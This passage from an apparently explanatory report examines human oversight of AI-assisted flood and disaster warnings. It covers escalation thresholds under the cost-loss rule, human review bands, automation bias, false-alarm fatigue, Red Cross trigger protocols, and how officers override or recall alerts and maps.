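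Trusting operators more has dangers too. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's use of the Patriot with the Navy's use of its AEGIS combat system, which they describe as biased toward the human. The AEGIS crew of the Vincennes overruled a correct identification.

### Rainstorm warnings that nobody checked

In July 2026 China's weather authorities took action against a public-service platform that had texted residents about extreme rain. 王 (2026) reported in the Beijing News article *乱发AI生成的暴雨预警，一平台被查处* that the platform had used AI to gather scattered information from the internet, write a warning and send it out automatically. The platform did not check with the local weather service at any stage, and the service's forecast was very different. The authorities said the warning had no scientific basis and could cause needless panic. The article does not name the platform or give the number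 of people who received the text.

Officials summoned the person in charge of the platform. They ordered the platform to stop publishing weather information, delete what it had published, explain the violation and set a timetable for correcting it. The report mentions no fine, although Chinese law allows one of up to 50,000 yuan.

The Patriot crews had little time and poor evidence, whereas the platform could have got good evidence by phoning the weather service. Nothing in the report suggests it lacked the time, but no step in its process required anyone to call. An input check would have raised doubts about a forecast assembled from scraps of web text, and an approval step would have given someone a chance to compare it with the official forecast. A clerk who checked only tone and spelling would probably have let it through.

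A complaint from a member of the public revealed the error, and relying on complaints makes recalls slow. Deleting the warning from the platform would not have removed it from phones that had already received it, and 王 mentions no correction sent to the recipients.

China's rules also control warnings at the level of command. Only official weather stations may issue public forecasts and severe-weather warnings, so the platform had no authority to send its text even if the rain had come. The same report says that bloggers who used AI weather models to publish their own forecasts for Typhoon Bavi are also suspected of breaking the law. Some of those forecasts may have been good. The restriction stops wrong warnings without anyone having to judge the software, but it also stops correct ones and leaves residents entirely dependent on the official service, even when it is late or mistaken.

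### Should people decide earlier?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* that late human checks are least reliable in the situations where people most want them. A mistake in a city's permit office is visible and someone can reverse it the next week, but in a crisis there is little time and a mistake may be permanent. Santoro writes that human intervention at that stage is often too slow and too inconsistent, and that it depends on the same biases and gaps in information that the system was meant to address. He wants people to exercise their judgment earlier, when they design the system.

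One of his examples is an AI system that sends too many police patrols to minority neighborhoods. Dispatchers could override its recommendations one at a time, but the skewed training data would remain, and each override would also affect patrols in other neighborhoods. Correcting the data and the definition of risk would deal with the cause.

Another example is a reported threat involving a white van. White vans are common, so officers look at how a van moves and where and when it appears. Santoro argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide officers, developers can build them into the model, which will apply them consistently. By the same reasoning, if a duty officer always discounts the radar during hail, the county should program that correction instead of relying on her to remember it at 2 a.m.

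He developed the argument for military readers in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Any system that looks for threats will miss some and wrongly flag others, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. He says that how to balance them is a matter of policy, so accountable leaders should decide it in advance. Otherwise the balance will vary with who is on shift and how tired that person is.

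Both essays rely on imagined cases and offer no measurements, but the experiments on automated advice give them some support. SAPEA also partly agrees with Santoro. It recommends that agencies set thresholds for action and principles for prioritization before a crisis, independently of the tool they use, so that officials can justify their decisions even when the outcome is bad.

The main reply is that designers can't foresee every case. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of domain shift that few designers would have expected. Models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Good testing can reveal some of a model's limits, but nobody can test for a disaster that has no precedent. SAPEA adds that responders sometimes have to redefine the problem when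 their first approach fails, which it considers beyond AI's present abilities.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Santoro questions whether a single operator under extreme pressure would handle a novel situation better than a model trained on extensive data. If neither can interpret the situation correctly, a rule that leaders chose calmly beforehand may be safer than improvisation.

The answer is persuasive when the operator and the model have the same information, which is the case Santoro has in mind. He rejects overrides by a person under extreme time pressure who has "no more information than the system itself possesses". A duty officer often does have more. Suppose a repair crew removed a floodgate that afternoon and the foreman phones to tell her. She now knows that the model's map is wrong near the gate, even if she is no better at forecasting than the model. Developers could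 add the gate's status to the next version, but they can't anticipate every fact that someone might phone in. SAPEA similarly points out that sensor networks alone can't capture community observations and unwritten local knowledge.

More information doesn't guarantee better decisions. The foreman may be describing the wrong gate, and the officer may believe him because she already distrusts the model. She also won't always notice when the model has gone wrong. Probasco and colleagues say that operators can easily observe a decline in performance in some instances but not in others.

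Santoro would still have people watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in its outputs, and step in when they find them. This works best when there are many outputs to compare. A missile battery or a police dispatch center may produce enough in a day to reveal a pattern. But a county may have one serious flood in ten years, and by the time its staff recognized a pattern of wrong evacuation alerts, the first alert would already have sent people the wrong way.

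The Patriot case partly supports both sides. People supervised the system and it still shot down friendly aircraft, as Santoro would expect. But the designers had prepared it for a different kind of battle, and the task force that studied the failure asked for more operator control.

Santoro is largely right about earthquake warnings, because they leave no time for a late check. When a river rises slowly, an officer with two hours and a telephone can learn things that no designer knew, and she can still use them if the cut-off was fixed in advance.

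### No evidence yet on the right level of control

Researchers have extensively studied human control of weapons, automated vehicles and medical systems. For crisis management, SAPEA found that there appears to be no evidence yet on which levels of control are adequate for different applications. SAPEA completed its review in less than six months and searched selectively, so it may have missed a study. But it was looking for advice to give the European Commission's emergency center, which could clearly have used such evidence.

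Findings from other fields are hard to apply to flood warning. A Patriot crew may be under fire, and a driver supervises one car on a road she can see. A flood duty officer may be responsible for 12 valleys out of her sight, relying on a model that hasn't been used in a serious flood for years. The most useful evidence would come from giving the same flood alerts to officers who had to approve each one and to officers who could only stop them, then comparing missed warnings, false warnings and minutes of delay.

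Without such a comparison, the time condition can only rule out forms of control that can't work. On the county's main river, a review takes 50 of the 180 minutes available, so both in-the-loop and on-the-loop control would fit. The director has to choose between them using her own judgment of how often the model errs, how often her staff would catch its errors, and whether a missed flood or a needless evacuation would do more harm.

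## How thresholds decide what goes to a person

The director must turn her view of how much harm a missed flood or a needless evacuation would do into numbers before it can affect the software. An escalation threshold is a preset value above which a case passes to a person, to a higher authority or to automatic action. If only doubtful cases are to reach people, the system needs two thresholds. A case goes to a person when the model's probability falls between them, in a range called the review band.

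### The cost-loss rule

Suppose evacuating a neighborhood costs C, whether or not the flood comes, and prevents a loss of L if it does. If the probability of flooding is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so evacuating is cheaper when pL > C, or p > C/L. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model, and *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922.

If C is $100,000 and L is $1,000,000, the threshold is 10%. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* uses the same value to explain the rule. Ten evacuations ordered at exactly 10% would cost $1,000,000, as much as the one flood would have, so the threshold isn't reckless even though nine of the ten would be needless.

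Any yes-or-no forecast implies such a ratio, even if nobody chose it. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) point out that a forecaster who leaves out the probability is assuming something about the users' costs and losses. The damage map of the tornado town colored a building red above a probability of 0.5, which suits someone for whom acting costs half as much as the loss it prevents. A rescue team that can search a house in ten minutes needs a much lower threshold, and an official who orders demolitions needs a much higher one. If the map keeps its probabilities, each can apply a different threshold.

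The costs also depend on whose costs the agency counts. Residents who leave lose wages and sleep, which don't appear in the county's budget. A county that counted only its own spending would set C too low and evacuate people too readily.

### The review band

Suppose the county can send a survey crew to the riverbank for R = $5,000, and the crew's forecast is always right. The county then evacuates only if the flood is coming, so review costs R + pC on average.

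| Probability of flooding | Do nothing | Evacuate | Review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $3,000 | $100,000 | $5,300 |
| 2% | $20,000 | $100,000 | $7,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $15,000 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $100,000 | $65,000 |
| 97% | $970,000 | $100,000 | $102,000 |

Review beats doing nothing when R + pC < pL, and it beats evacuating when R + pC < C. Rearranging gives the band in which review pays:

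R/(L − C) < p < 1 − R/C

With these figures, a person should check the alert when the probability of a flood is between about 0.6% and 95%. At lower probabilities checking wastes money, and at higher ones the county should evacuate without checking. If a review cost more than $90,000, it would not be worth doing at any probability.

Human review saves the most, $85,000, when the predicted probability of a flood is 10%, because evacuating and doing nothing then have equal expected costs. A missed flood costs far more than a false alarm, so the most valuable cases to check are ones with a low predicted probability. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows that the common intuition, that people should review the cases nearest 50%, is correct if the aim is to get as many cases right as possible and every error counts the same.

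Computer scientists developed similar rules using a different approach. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) traces them to Chow's rejection rule, under which a classifier gives no answer when its confidence is low.

A band as wide as 0.6% to 95% can be impractical. Muric and Minton simulated a classifier with half its scores clustered toward 0% and half toward 100%. This band would send about 90% of that classifier's cases to a person, because hardly any of the low scores are below 0.6%.

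### What automation bias does to the band

Real reviewers miss things, and a reviewer who tends to accept the model's answer helps less than the table suggests. How much less depends on what the software would have done without a reviewer.

Above C/L, it would have evacuated, so her only contribution is to stop false alerts. Take 100 alerts with a probability of 60%. Forty are false, and each one she stops saves $100,000. Reviewing all 100 costs $500,000, so she has to stop more than five of the 40, or 12.5%, to be worth the cost. In general, a reviewer who passes every true alert and catches a share d of the false ones is worth the cost only if

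d > R/((1 − p)C)

At a probability of 90%, only ten alerts in 100 are false, and a reviewer has to catch more than half of them to be worth paying. The students in Skitka's flight simulator resisted 35% of the aid's wrong instructions. A reviewer who caught 35% of false alerts would be worth paying at a probability of 60% but not at 90%, and the top of the review band would fall from 95% to about 86%.

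The formula overstates her value, however, because it assumes that she never blocks a true alert. Blocking one costs the county $900,000 (the loss minus the cost of the evacuation that would have prevented it), as much as it saves by catching nine false alerts. If she stopped half of the 40 false alerts, the county would be $1,500,000 better off after paying for the reviews, but blocking just two of the 60 true ones would cost it $1,800,000. A reviewer who rejected correct advice 28% of the time and followed wrong advice 61% of the time, as participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did, would stop about 16 needless evacuations and block about 17 necessary ones, at a net cost of roughly $14 million. People would probably be more careful with an evacuation than with an experimental task, but when blocking a true alert costs this much, a county could reasonably require much better evidence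 to block an alert than to pass it.

When the probability of a flood is below C/L, the software would have done nothing, so the reviewer's job is to find the real floods. Of 100 cases with a 2% probability, two are real on average. Finding one saves $900,000 and reviewing all 100 costs $500,000, so she has to find more than 28% of the real floods for the review to cover its cost. Automation bias here leads her to miss real floods (omission errors), since she would be right to agree that nothing is wrong 98 times out of 100.

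A simpler test compares the reviewer's accuracy with the model's. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that sending cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if she is right more often than the model on those cases. The paper tested this with simulated reviewers and a model that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time to match the model on the cases she was sent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a related condition for software that reads documents. If 20% of fields still contain errors after human review, reviewing a field is never worthwhile when the software has at least an 80% chance of having read it correctly, however little the review costs.

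To find d, an agency has to measure how many false alerts its own reviewers catch. It can't work d out from the cost of a flood or a survey crew, and it can set few thresholds sensibly without d.

### When the other assumptions fail

The rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. If its scores are too extreme, cases that should go to a person fall outside the band. Suppose the model gives 1,000 cases a score of 0.3%, which is below the band, but 2% of them are real floods. No person would review those 20 floods. Calibration is also hard to check at the lower end of the band. Among 1,000 past cases scored at 0.6%, an agency would expect six floods, but chance alone could easily make it three or nine.

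Yu and colleagues' results suggest that this matters in practice. They weighted a missed warm day 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false alarm three times as heavily as a review. A day the model called safe therefore went to review if the model's chance of being wrong exceeded 1%, while a day it called dangerous went only if that chance exceeded 33%. They compared Chow's rule, which used the model's own confidence, with a more elaborate estimate of the risk of error. The elaborate estimate ranked the model's mistakes slightly better, but it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%, and its weighted total of errors and reviews was higher. It had to be accurate near 1%, and the researchers had only 1,195 examples to fit it with.

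The table assumes that evacuating after review works as well as evacuating immediately. If waiting adds a loss of D whenever the flood is real, review beats immediate evacuation only when p < (C − R)/(C + D). With D = $100,000, the top of the review band falls from 95% to 47.5%, while the bottom barely changes. The most likely floods should then trigger an automatic alert, and people should spend their time reviewing less likely ones. Holding the automatic alerts for approval would cost more, though an official may find it hard to defend a system that sends its most drastic alerts without it.

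**The 10% threshold assumes that action prevents the whole loss.** Evacuation protects people from a flood but not their houses. If acting prevents only half of L, the threshold doubles to 20%. Warnings can also fail because people ignore them. In Roulston and Smith's model, a fixed share of people who ignore every warning doesn't change the best threshold, because those people never act and so never bear the cost of acting. The best threshold does change if people become less willing to act as false alarms accumulate.

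### Four hundred cases a day

A survey crew is expensive, but most reviews happen at a desk and cost a few dollars in wages. By the formula, almost every case would then be worth reviewing, but the staff run out of time long before the money runs out.

Suppose a regional center's models put 400 cases a day inside the review band, and each takes six minutes. That is 40 hours of work, enough for five people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Two reviewers could handle 160 cases. The center could ask them to look at all 400 for 2.4 minutes each, but people with less time accept more wrong answers, as in Rastogi's experiment.

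The county would do better to choose the 160 cases in which a review saves the most. Yu and colleagues prove that an agency with a limited number of reviews minimizes its costs by ranking cases by expected saving, and that each extra review then saves no more than the one before. With the county's costs, a good review saves an expected p(L − C) below the 10% threshold and (1 − p)C above it, before subtracting the cost of the review. That is $45,000 for a case at 5% and $40,000 for a case at 60%, so reviewers should open the 5% case first, even though a queue sorted by probability would put it near the bottom.

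The center can get much the same result by raising R in the formula until the staff can handle the number of cases. The higher R accounts for the value of the other case a reviewer could have opened. At R = $40,000, for example, the band narrows to between 4.4% and 60%. The software applies the cost-loss rule to cases outside the band, sending alerts for those above it and none for those below.

A daily average also doesn't show bursts like the one in the county's side valleys. If 200 of the 400 cases arrive within two hours of a storm, even five reviewers working at once can finish only 100 of them in that time. The other 100 have to wait, and the formula leaves out the harm that delay can cause.

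### False-alarm fatigue

False-alarm fatigue is a decline in people's response to warnings after earlier ones proved false. It matters for thresholds because a low C/L produces many false alarms. Roulston and Smith apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Responding to an alarm costs the villagers $60 (six people each lose an hour's work at $10), and a wolf costs them $600 (three sheep at $200 each). C/L is therefore 10%, and the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is higher than that. The villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms, much sooner than was in their interest.

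If real people behave like the villagers, a forecaster can do better with a threshold above C/L. Roulston and Smith calculated how much higher it should be under assumed rates of compliance. In one version, the share of people who act equals the warning threshold, so a 30% threshold leads 30% of people to act on a warning. If acting costs almost nothing compared with the loss and forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best threshold is about 58%. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather at the time, which looks much too high by the ordinary rule.

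The advantage shrinks when events are rare and people tolerate very few false alarms. Adjusting the threshold then reduced expected costs by less than 5%, because people responded only to near-certain forecasts and hardly any were near certain. Roulston and Smith's result depends on how false alarms affect compliance, which they say is poorly understood.

About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). The best-known evidence of fatigue comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which used differences in the false-alarm ratio across the country to explain tornado casualties from 1986 onward. It found strong statistical evidence that a higher recent ratio in an area significantly increases deaths and injuries, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's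 *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The newspaper also quotes Spann, who has no doubt that people died in 2011 because of the high ratio. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false at that time.

Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern states. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in people's counties nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took protective action. Residents believed warnings were more accurate than they were, and their idea of the local ratio did not correlate with the real one. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

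Casualties show what happened, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. The surveys relied on people's own accounts of how they respond, which may differ from what they do when a siren sounds. The survey results still weaken the usual explanation, since it is hard to see how people could grow tired of a ratio they don't know, though they could be reacting to one or two memorable false alarms. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) accepts the fatigue hypothesis, stating that warnings for hazards with a high false-alarm ratio become less effective at triggering early action over time. It also advises agencies to be open about false alarms, because transparency can reduce skepticism.

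This evidence is too mixed to justify a threshold several times higher than C/L. Such a threshold would certainly cause real events to be missed, and the fatigue it prevents may be slight. Explaining a false alarm afterwards takes little effort and doesn't cause any events to be missed.

Reviewers may be more prone to fatigue than the public because they see every false alert. At the bottom of the county's band, an officer would open about 180 cases to find one flood. After a few weeks she may dismiss such cases by habit, and the value of d or of her search for real floods would fall even if the model stayed the same.

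### Thresholds in a Red Cross protocol

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) pays for action before a disaster under Early Action Protocols. Each protocol sets out in advance which forecast releases the money and what the local society will do with it. A protocol often has a readiness trigger, which puts an organization on standby, and an action trigger, which starts the work. allAfrica's *COP30* explains the two triggers using the example of Hurricane Melissa, which struck the Caribbean in October 2025.

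Madagascar's protocol for cyclones has both, along with a rule for stopping. These are its conditions, as set out in Anticipation Hub's *Getting ahead of Tropical Cyclone Gezani in Madagascar* (2026):

| Step | Condition |
|---|---|
| Readiness | At least one of three forecasting centers gives more than a 50% chance that a tropical storm or stronger will make landfall within seven days |
| Activation | Madagascar's weather service forecasts landfall in 48 to 72 hours with winds above 118 km/h |
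| Stop | 24 to 48 hours before landfall, the track has changed significantly and communities have not yet mobilized |

The threshold for the first step is lower than for the second. Any of the three centers can start preparations for a fairly weak storm, but only the national service can release the main effort. This fits the cost-loss rule, because preparing costs little and a low C justifies acting on weaker evidence.

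The Malagasy Red Cross activated the protocol on 9 February 2026, two days before Gezani came ashore. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation* (2026) describes a partial activation with a budget of 38,480 Swiss francs to assist 7,300 people. Volunteers made 600 home visits, and warnings by radio and in person reached an estimated 80,000 to 100,000 people. Provisional reports listed at least 31 deaths and more than 17,000 destroyed houses. The threshold correctly signalled the storm, but these figures can't show how many people the early action saved.

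The stop rule applies only until communities know that help is coming. Until then, staff can return supplies to the warehouse. After that, the Red Cross continues whatever the forecast, because canceling promised help could cause social tension. The cost-loss rule also favors continuing. If the county has already spent $80,000 of a $100,000 evacuation, finishing it costs only $20,000, so the county should continue unless the probability of flooding falls below 2%. The threshold for stopping should therefore be lower than the one for starting. A gap between them also keeps the county from starting and canceling the same evacuation several times in a night when the forecast hovers around 10%.

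IFRC's *Summary of the Early Action Protocol* (2026), for river floods in Cameroon, gives water levels for starting the plan but none for stopping it. Readiness begins at 584.9 centimeters at one station, about 25 days before the expected impact downstream. Activation follows at 620 centimeters at another station, four days before the river overflows. The plan stops if the conditions subside, so someone has to decide during the flood how far the water must fall.

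The Philippine protocol for typhoons has no stop mechanism, which IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Summary* (2024) attributes to the lead time of only three days. But Madagascar's protocol activates no earlier and can still be stopped, at least while the supplies are in the warehouse. An earlier Philippine protocol, published by ReliefWeb, stated that a later change in the typhoon's track or strength would not cancel activities other than moving livestock.

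The Philippine case is closer to AI-generated maps, because two of its three triggers use the output of an impact model from 510, the Netherlands Red Cross's data team. One is met when the model predicts, 72 hours before landfall, damage to 10% of houses in at least three municipalities of a province. Under the other, the Red Cross acts on a 50% chance that the typhoon will completely damage more than 200,000 houses, a 60% chance of more than 160,000, a 70% chance of more than 90,000 or an 80% chance of more than 50,000.

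Under the plain cost-loss rule, with a fixed cost of acting and a loss proportional to the number of houses, probability times houses would be the same at every step. In this protocol, the product falls from 100,000 at the first step to 40,000 at the last. The protocol therefore requires a much larger expected loss when the forecast is uncertain, which suggests it was designed particularly to avoid acting in vain. The comparison is rough because each step gives a minimum number of houses rather than an average.

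The third trigger uses the national weather service's wind forecast and needs no impact model. Anticipation Hub's *EAP Activation Philippines Typhoon 2025* (2025) cites this trigger for the Philippine Red Cross's activation of the protocol in November 2025.

### Why agencies fix thresholds before the crisis

SAPEA wants agencies to decide in advance on both the trigger and the loss function, which states how much each kind of bad outcome counts, and to consider fairness and proportionality as well as expected losses. AI systems should work within these rules and never redefine them. A model update can change them without anyone noticing. For example, if a supplier's update raises all scores slightly, a cut-off of 0.5 will trigger more evacuations even though no official decided there should be more.

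The Philippine protocol only partly meets SAPEA's standard that such rules be independent of the tool, because two of its triggers are defined by one model's output. If 510 changed the model, the Red Cross would have to check whether the same typhoons still met the "10% of houses" threshold. It would not have to do this for a trigger based on wind speed, which means the same thing whoever forecasts it.

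SAPEA cites the trial over the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, as a warning of the legal risks when people confuse an uncertain forecast with a rule for deciding. Expert advisers to the government met to assess the danger after months of small tremors in the area. Less than a week later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter over reassurances given to residents. An appeals court later cleared the scientists and reduced the official's sentence.

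Suppose the authorities had decided beforehand to evacuate only if the chance of a major earthquake within a week exceeded 1%, and the scientists had estimated it at 0.1%. The authorities would not have evacuated the town, and people would still have died. But the scientists would have been responsible only for their estimate, and the officials for a threshold that anyone could have challenged before the tremors began. A threshold would not have excused falsely reassuring residents. They would still have needed to know the probability, because a chance too small to justify evacuating a town may be large enough for a family to choose to sleep outdoors.

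A written threshold can also prompt action that would not otherwise happen. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative observes that many humanitarian systems identify and map risks without acting on them, and that decision thresholds often determine whether a warning leads to action.

### Events outside the rule

Thresholds are based on past events, so they may be wrong for an event unlike any before. SAPEA notes that many extreme-weather models assume the future will resemble the past, although newer methods are getting better at generalizing to new conditions. Even a threshold in centimeters depends on history. Cameroon's protocol has a second activation trigger at Lake Maga, set at the 80th percentile of past water levels. If the lake silts up or someone raises a dike, the same reading will indicate a different level of danger.

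One predictable failure involves typhoons that strengthen quickly, which may look harmless 72 hours before landfall, when the Philippine model must produce its prediction. PreventionWeb's *Impact-based forecasting for anticipatory action to typhoons in the Philippines* acknowledges that the model can't capture these typhoons because its accuracy depends on the forecast it receives. The Red Cross included the wind-speed trigger partly to deal with this problem. In October 2022, Typhoon Paeng met the conditions of an earlier protocol with only 56 hours left. The Philippine Red Cross asked to act anyway, and the request was granted as an exception, according to *Philippines Typhoon Paeng EAP Early Action Update*.

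An agency can write such exceptions into the rule. The current Philippine protocol also allows activation when a technical working group verifies that early action could reduce a severe impact, subject to further conditions. This lets people act when the numbers are wrong, but an exception that anyone could use at any time would remove the accountability the threshold was meant to provide. So the agency has to name who may invoke the exception and record the reason each time it is used.

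Threshold reviews also have to cover cases in which no action was triggered, because missed disasters would show up there. IFRC reports that the Philippine Red Cross reviewed both its activations and its non-activations in February 2025. But evidence accumulates slowly. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) covers a simplified type of protocol introduced in 2022. By June 2025, IFRC had approved 21 of these protocols, and only five had been activated.

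Software can help by detecting cases unlike the training data. Yu and colleagues added a check that measured how far each day's conditions were from that data. When they were far from it, the check assumed the model had at least a 50% chance of being wrong. When the system was moved to ten other river stations, the check flagged every case for review. Reviewing every case produced the lowest costs at eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewers were perfect and unlimited in number. The check also can't detect a change in how the river responds to familiar weather.

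An unprecedented flood would do the same to the regional center, sending every case to two reviewers who can handle 160 a day. The cost-loss rule can't decide the cases they can't get to, because it needs a probability and the model's probabilities are no longer credible. The center needs another rule, also set in advance, for those cases. The director might choose to evacuate a neighborhood behind a weak embankment but wait on a car park.

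## How a person overrides or recalls a single map or alert

At 9:40 p.m. in the county with the town bridge, the duty officer is checking the model's map of streets likely to flood from about 2 a.m. The map includes Station Road, but she remembers that contractors built a flood wall along it in August. If she leaves the road on the map and the wall holds, the alert will send 60 households out into the rain unnecessarily, but if she takes it off and the wall fails, they will be asleep when the water arrives.

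SAPEA says an agency should prepare for such moments with clearly identified decision points, explicit criteria for overriding, traceable decision logs and rehearsed escalation paths. The county has its decision points, including the approval she is about to give. The other three determine whether she can act on her doubt in the 70 minutes before the alert must go out.

### From doubt to a changed map

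She happened to remember the wall, but another officer might have approved the map. An agency can rely less on memory by putting likely reasons for doubt next to the map. SAPEA suggests uncertainty bands and cues for when not to use a tool. Here, a note that the ground heights date from March would prompt any officer to ask what the county has built since. She might also notice that a gauge is falling while the forecast rises, or that the map shows a street flooded but the lower streets on either side dry.

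She then needs evidence that doesn't come from the model. The public works engineer on call can tell her how high the wall is and whether its gate is shut, and a patrol can go and look. The next county's map is not independent evidence if it uses the same radar, and a caller's warning that Station Road will flood is not independent if he got it from the county's own map.

The written criteria might let her add a street on her own judgment, but remove one only if the hydrologist agrees and someone has confirmed the reason on site or from records. Removing a street should be harder because a household that gets a needless warning loses a night's sleep, while one that gets no warning may drown. A criterion such as "serious doubt" would be too vague to guide her decision or to let anyone evaluate it afterwards.

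If the hydrologist doesn't answer within five minutes, she calls the deputy director. If nobody has agreed by 10:40, Station Road stays on the map. Rehearsals would show whether the phone numbers work and whether the deputy understands what she has to decide.

The officer also has to choose whether to correct the model or edit the map. A technician could add the wall to the ground heights and rerun the model, which would also show where the wall diverts the water, but that might take longer than she has. Editing the map takes seconds, but the model runs every 15 minutes, and its next run will put Station Road back unless the software keeps her edit. If the edit never expires and the wall starts to leak at midnight, it will hide the model's new warning. An override therefore needs to expire after a set time, perhaps an hour, unless she renews it.

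The log should record the model's original answer and probability, the evidence, the names, the time and the expiry. Without the original answer, nobody can later tell whether the change was an improvement. The person who changes the map also has to tell everyone working from the old one, including the incident commander, the staff answering calls and the officer who takes over at midnight. The developers also need to know about the missing wall so they can correct the omission before the next flood.

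### The review screen

Software can make overriding so slow that hardly anyone does it. The damage map of the tornado town had 900 red buildings, of which 475 were false alarms. Suppose accepting a label takes two seconds because the "accept" button is already highlighted, while rejecting one takes 90 seconds because it opens a form. Accepting all 900 labels would take half an hour, but accepting the correct ones and rejecting the false alarms would take about 12 hours. A reviewer with one hour couldn't reject all the false alarms even if she spotted every one.

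A highlighted button also looks like a recommendation, and pressing Enter out of habit selects it. Requiring a reason only for disagreement affects who takes the blame. If the reviewer rejects a red label and the house turns out to be rubble, her name and mistaken reason are on file, whereas a wrong label she accepts is recorded as a routine approval, and people will probably blame the model.

A screen designed against automation bias could have these features:

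| Feature | Mistake it should prevent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer sees the raw image and gives her own answer before the model's appears | Starting from the model's answer | Extra seconds for every case |
| The raw image then stays beside the map, at the same scale | Judging a roof by the color drawn over it | Smaller pictures |
| The map shows probabilities, the image date and unassessed areas | Treating 0.52 like 0.98, or a blank area as safe | Clutter |
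| "Accept", "change" and "reject" are the same size, with none selected | Approving by habit | Slower approval of correct labels |
| Every choice requires a tap on a short list of evidence, which includes "none" | Accepting to avoid paperwork | Reviewers may tap the first item |
| A preview shows the final text, the area and the number of recipients | Missing an error in the message itself | One more step before sending |

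Asking for the reviewer's answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which has had mixed results in experiments. SAPEA reports that prompts to reconsider an AI output can reduce inappropriate reliance, especially if they anticipate a particular misconception. Asking "Could this be a tarpaulin?" is therefore likely to work better than asking "Are you sure?" The "none" option lets an officer admit that she checked nothing. If officers choose "none" for half of the approvals at 3 a.m., their manager knows that the night shift needs more people or fewer cases.

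Used together, these features could still be too slow. At ten seconds each, the 900 buildings would take two and a half hours, and an officer with five minutes to warn a side valley has no time for the full screen. The county could keep the full version for damage maps and slow rivers, and give the side valleys only the equal buttons and the preview.

### What the Common Alerting Protocol can take back

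Once an alert has gone out, the officer can only recall it. Many warning systems use the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a standard format that lets an agency send the same message to phones, broadcasters and other channels at once. The standards body OASIS published the current version, *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, in 2010. Each message has an identifier, a sender, a sending time and a label that separates real alerts from exercises and tests. It also has a type, such as "alert", "update" or "cancel".

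An update or cancellation has to refer to the earlier message so that receiving systems can identify which one it replaces. Google's *Event changes or expiration*, instructions for agencies that publish alert feeds, lists three ways to end an alert, in order of preference: an expiry time set at the start, an update marked "all clear", and a cancellation. An expiry time works even if the staff are busy or have lost their connection. But it can't correct a false alert before that time, and if it is set too early, such as midnight for floodwater due at 2 a.m., people may think the danger is over.

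Cancelling stops further transmission but doesn't remove a message from a phone that has already shown it. *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (Fowlkes, 2018) reports that in January 2018 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted to require phones to keep alerts available for 24 hours unless the user deletes them. How many repeats a cancellation prevents depends on the phone company. According to letters from 2021 cited in the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), AT&T repeated alerts every 60 seconds, Verizon repeated them once after a minute, and T-Mobile repeated a test message every five minutes on its newer networks. With those settings, a cancellation after three minutes would come before T-Mobile's first repeat but after Verizon's only one.

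People who received a false alert need a new message. If the alert went to the wrong area, the agency has to send a correction there and a warning to the right area, because an update sent only to the right area won't reach the people who got the alert by mistake. The correction should also look different from the original, since an industry group told the FCC that people may mistake similar updates sent close together for duplicates.

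### Maps that people have already copied

An officer's correction can update the map on the county's website immediately, but it doesn't change a screenshot in a rescue team's group chat, and the county has no list of who has one. Deleting the original, as the Weather Service did with its Idaho forecast, doesn't warn anyone who saved a copy.

The county can at least make old copies recognizable. It can print a version number, the time of the data, an expiry time and a short web address inside the map image, close to the flooded streets so that people are less likely to crop them out. A volunteer who opens "Version 3, expires 9:15 p.m." at 11 p.m. will know he needs a newer map, even if he never hears about the correction. The expiry time should reflect how quickly the map goes out of date. A flood forecast that the county replaces every 15 minutes may need to expire within the hour, while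 a damage map can last until the next storm or aftershock.

SAPEA recommends versioned datasets, persistent identifiers and provenance logs (records of where data came from) for the data behind the map. With these, staff can find and withdraw every map made from a faulty gauge reading, not only the one that someone complained about.

A correction notice should identify the withdrawn version and the places affected, and explain what people there should do now. "Version 3 wrongly showed Mill Lane as dry. Leave Mill Lane by 11 p.m." is more useful than "An updated map is available." The county should keep Version 3 online, marked "withdrawn", so anyone with a copy can find out what was wrong with it.

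If a public alert links to a map, staff can correct the map after the alert has gone out. US phone alerts can't include images, so Los Angeles County (2025), in a letter to Congress, says that it puts a web address in every alert. The address leads to a page with a map of the emergency. The link doesn't help residents whose phones get the alert but can't load the page.

### Hawaii, January 2018

Official inquiries into two false alerts describe how recall worked in practice. Neither alert came from an AI model, but an agency in the United States would have to correct an AI-triggered alert through the same systems. The two cases are not evidence of how often AI models err.

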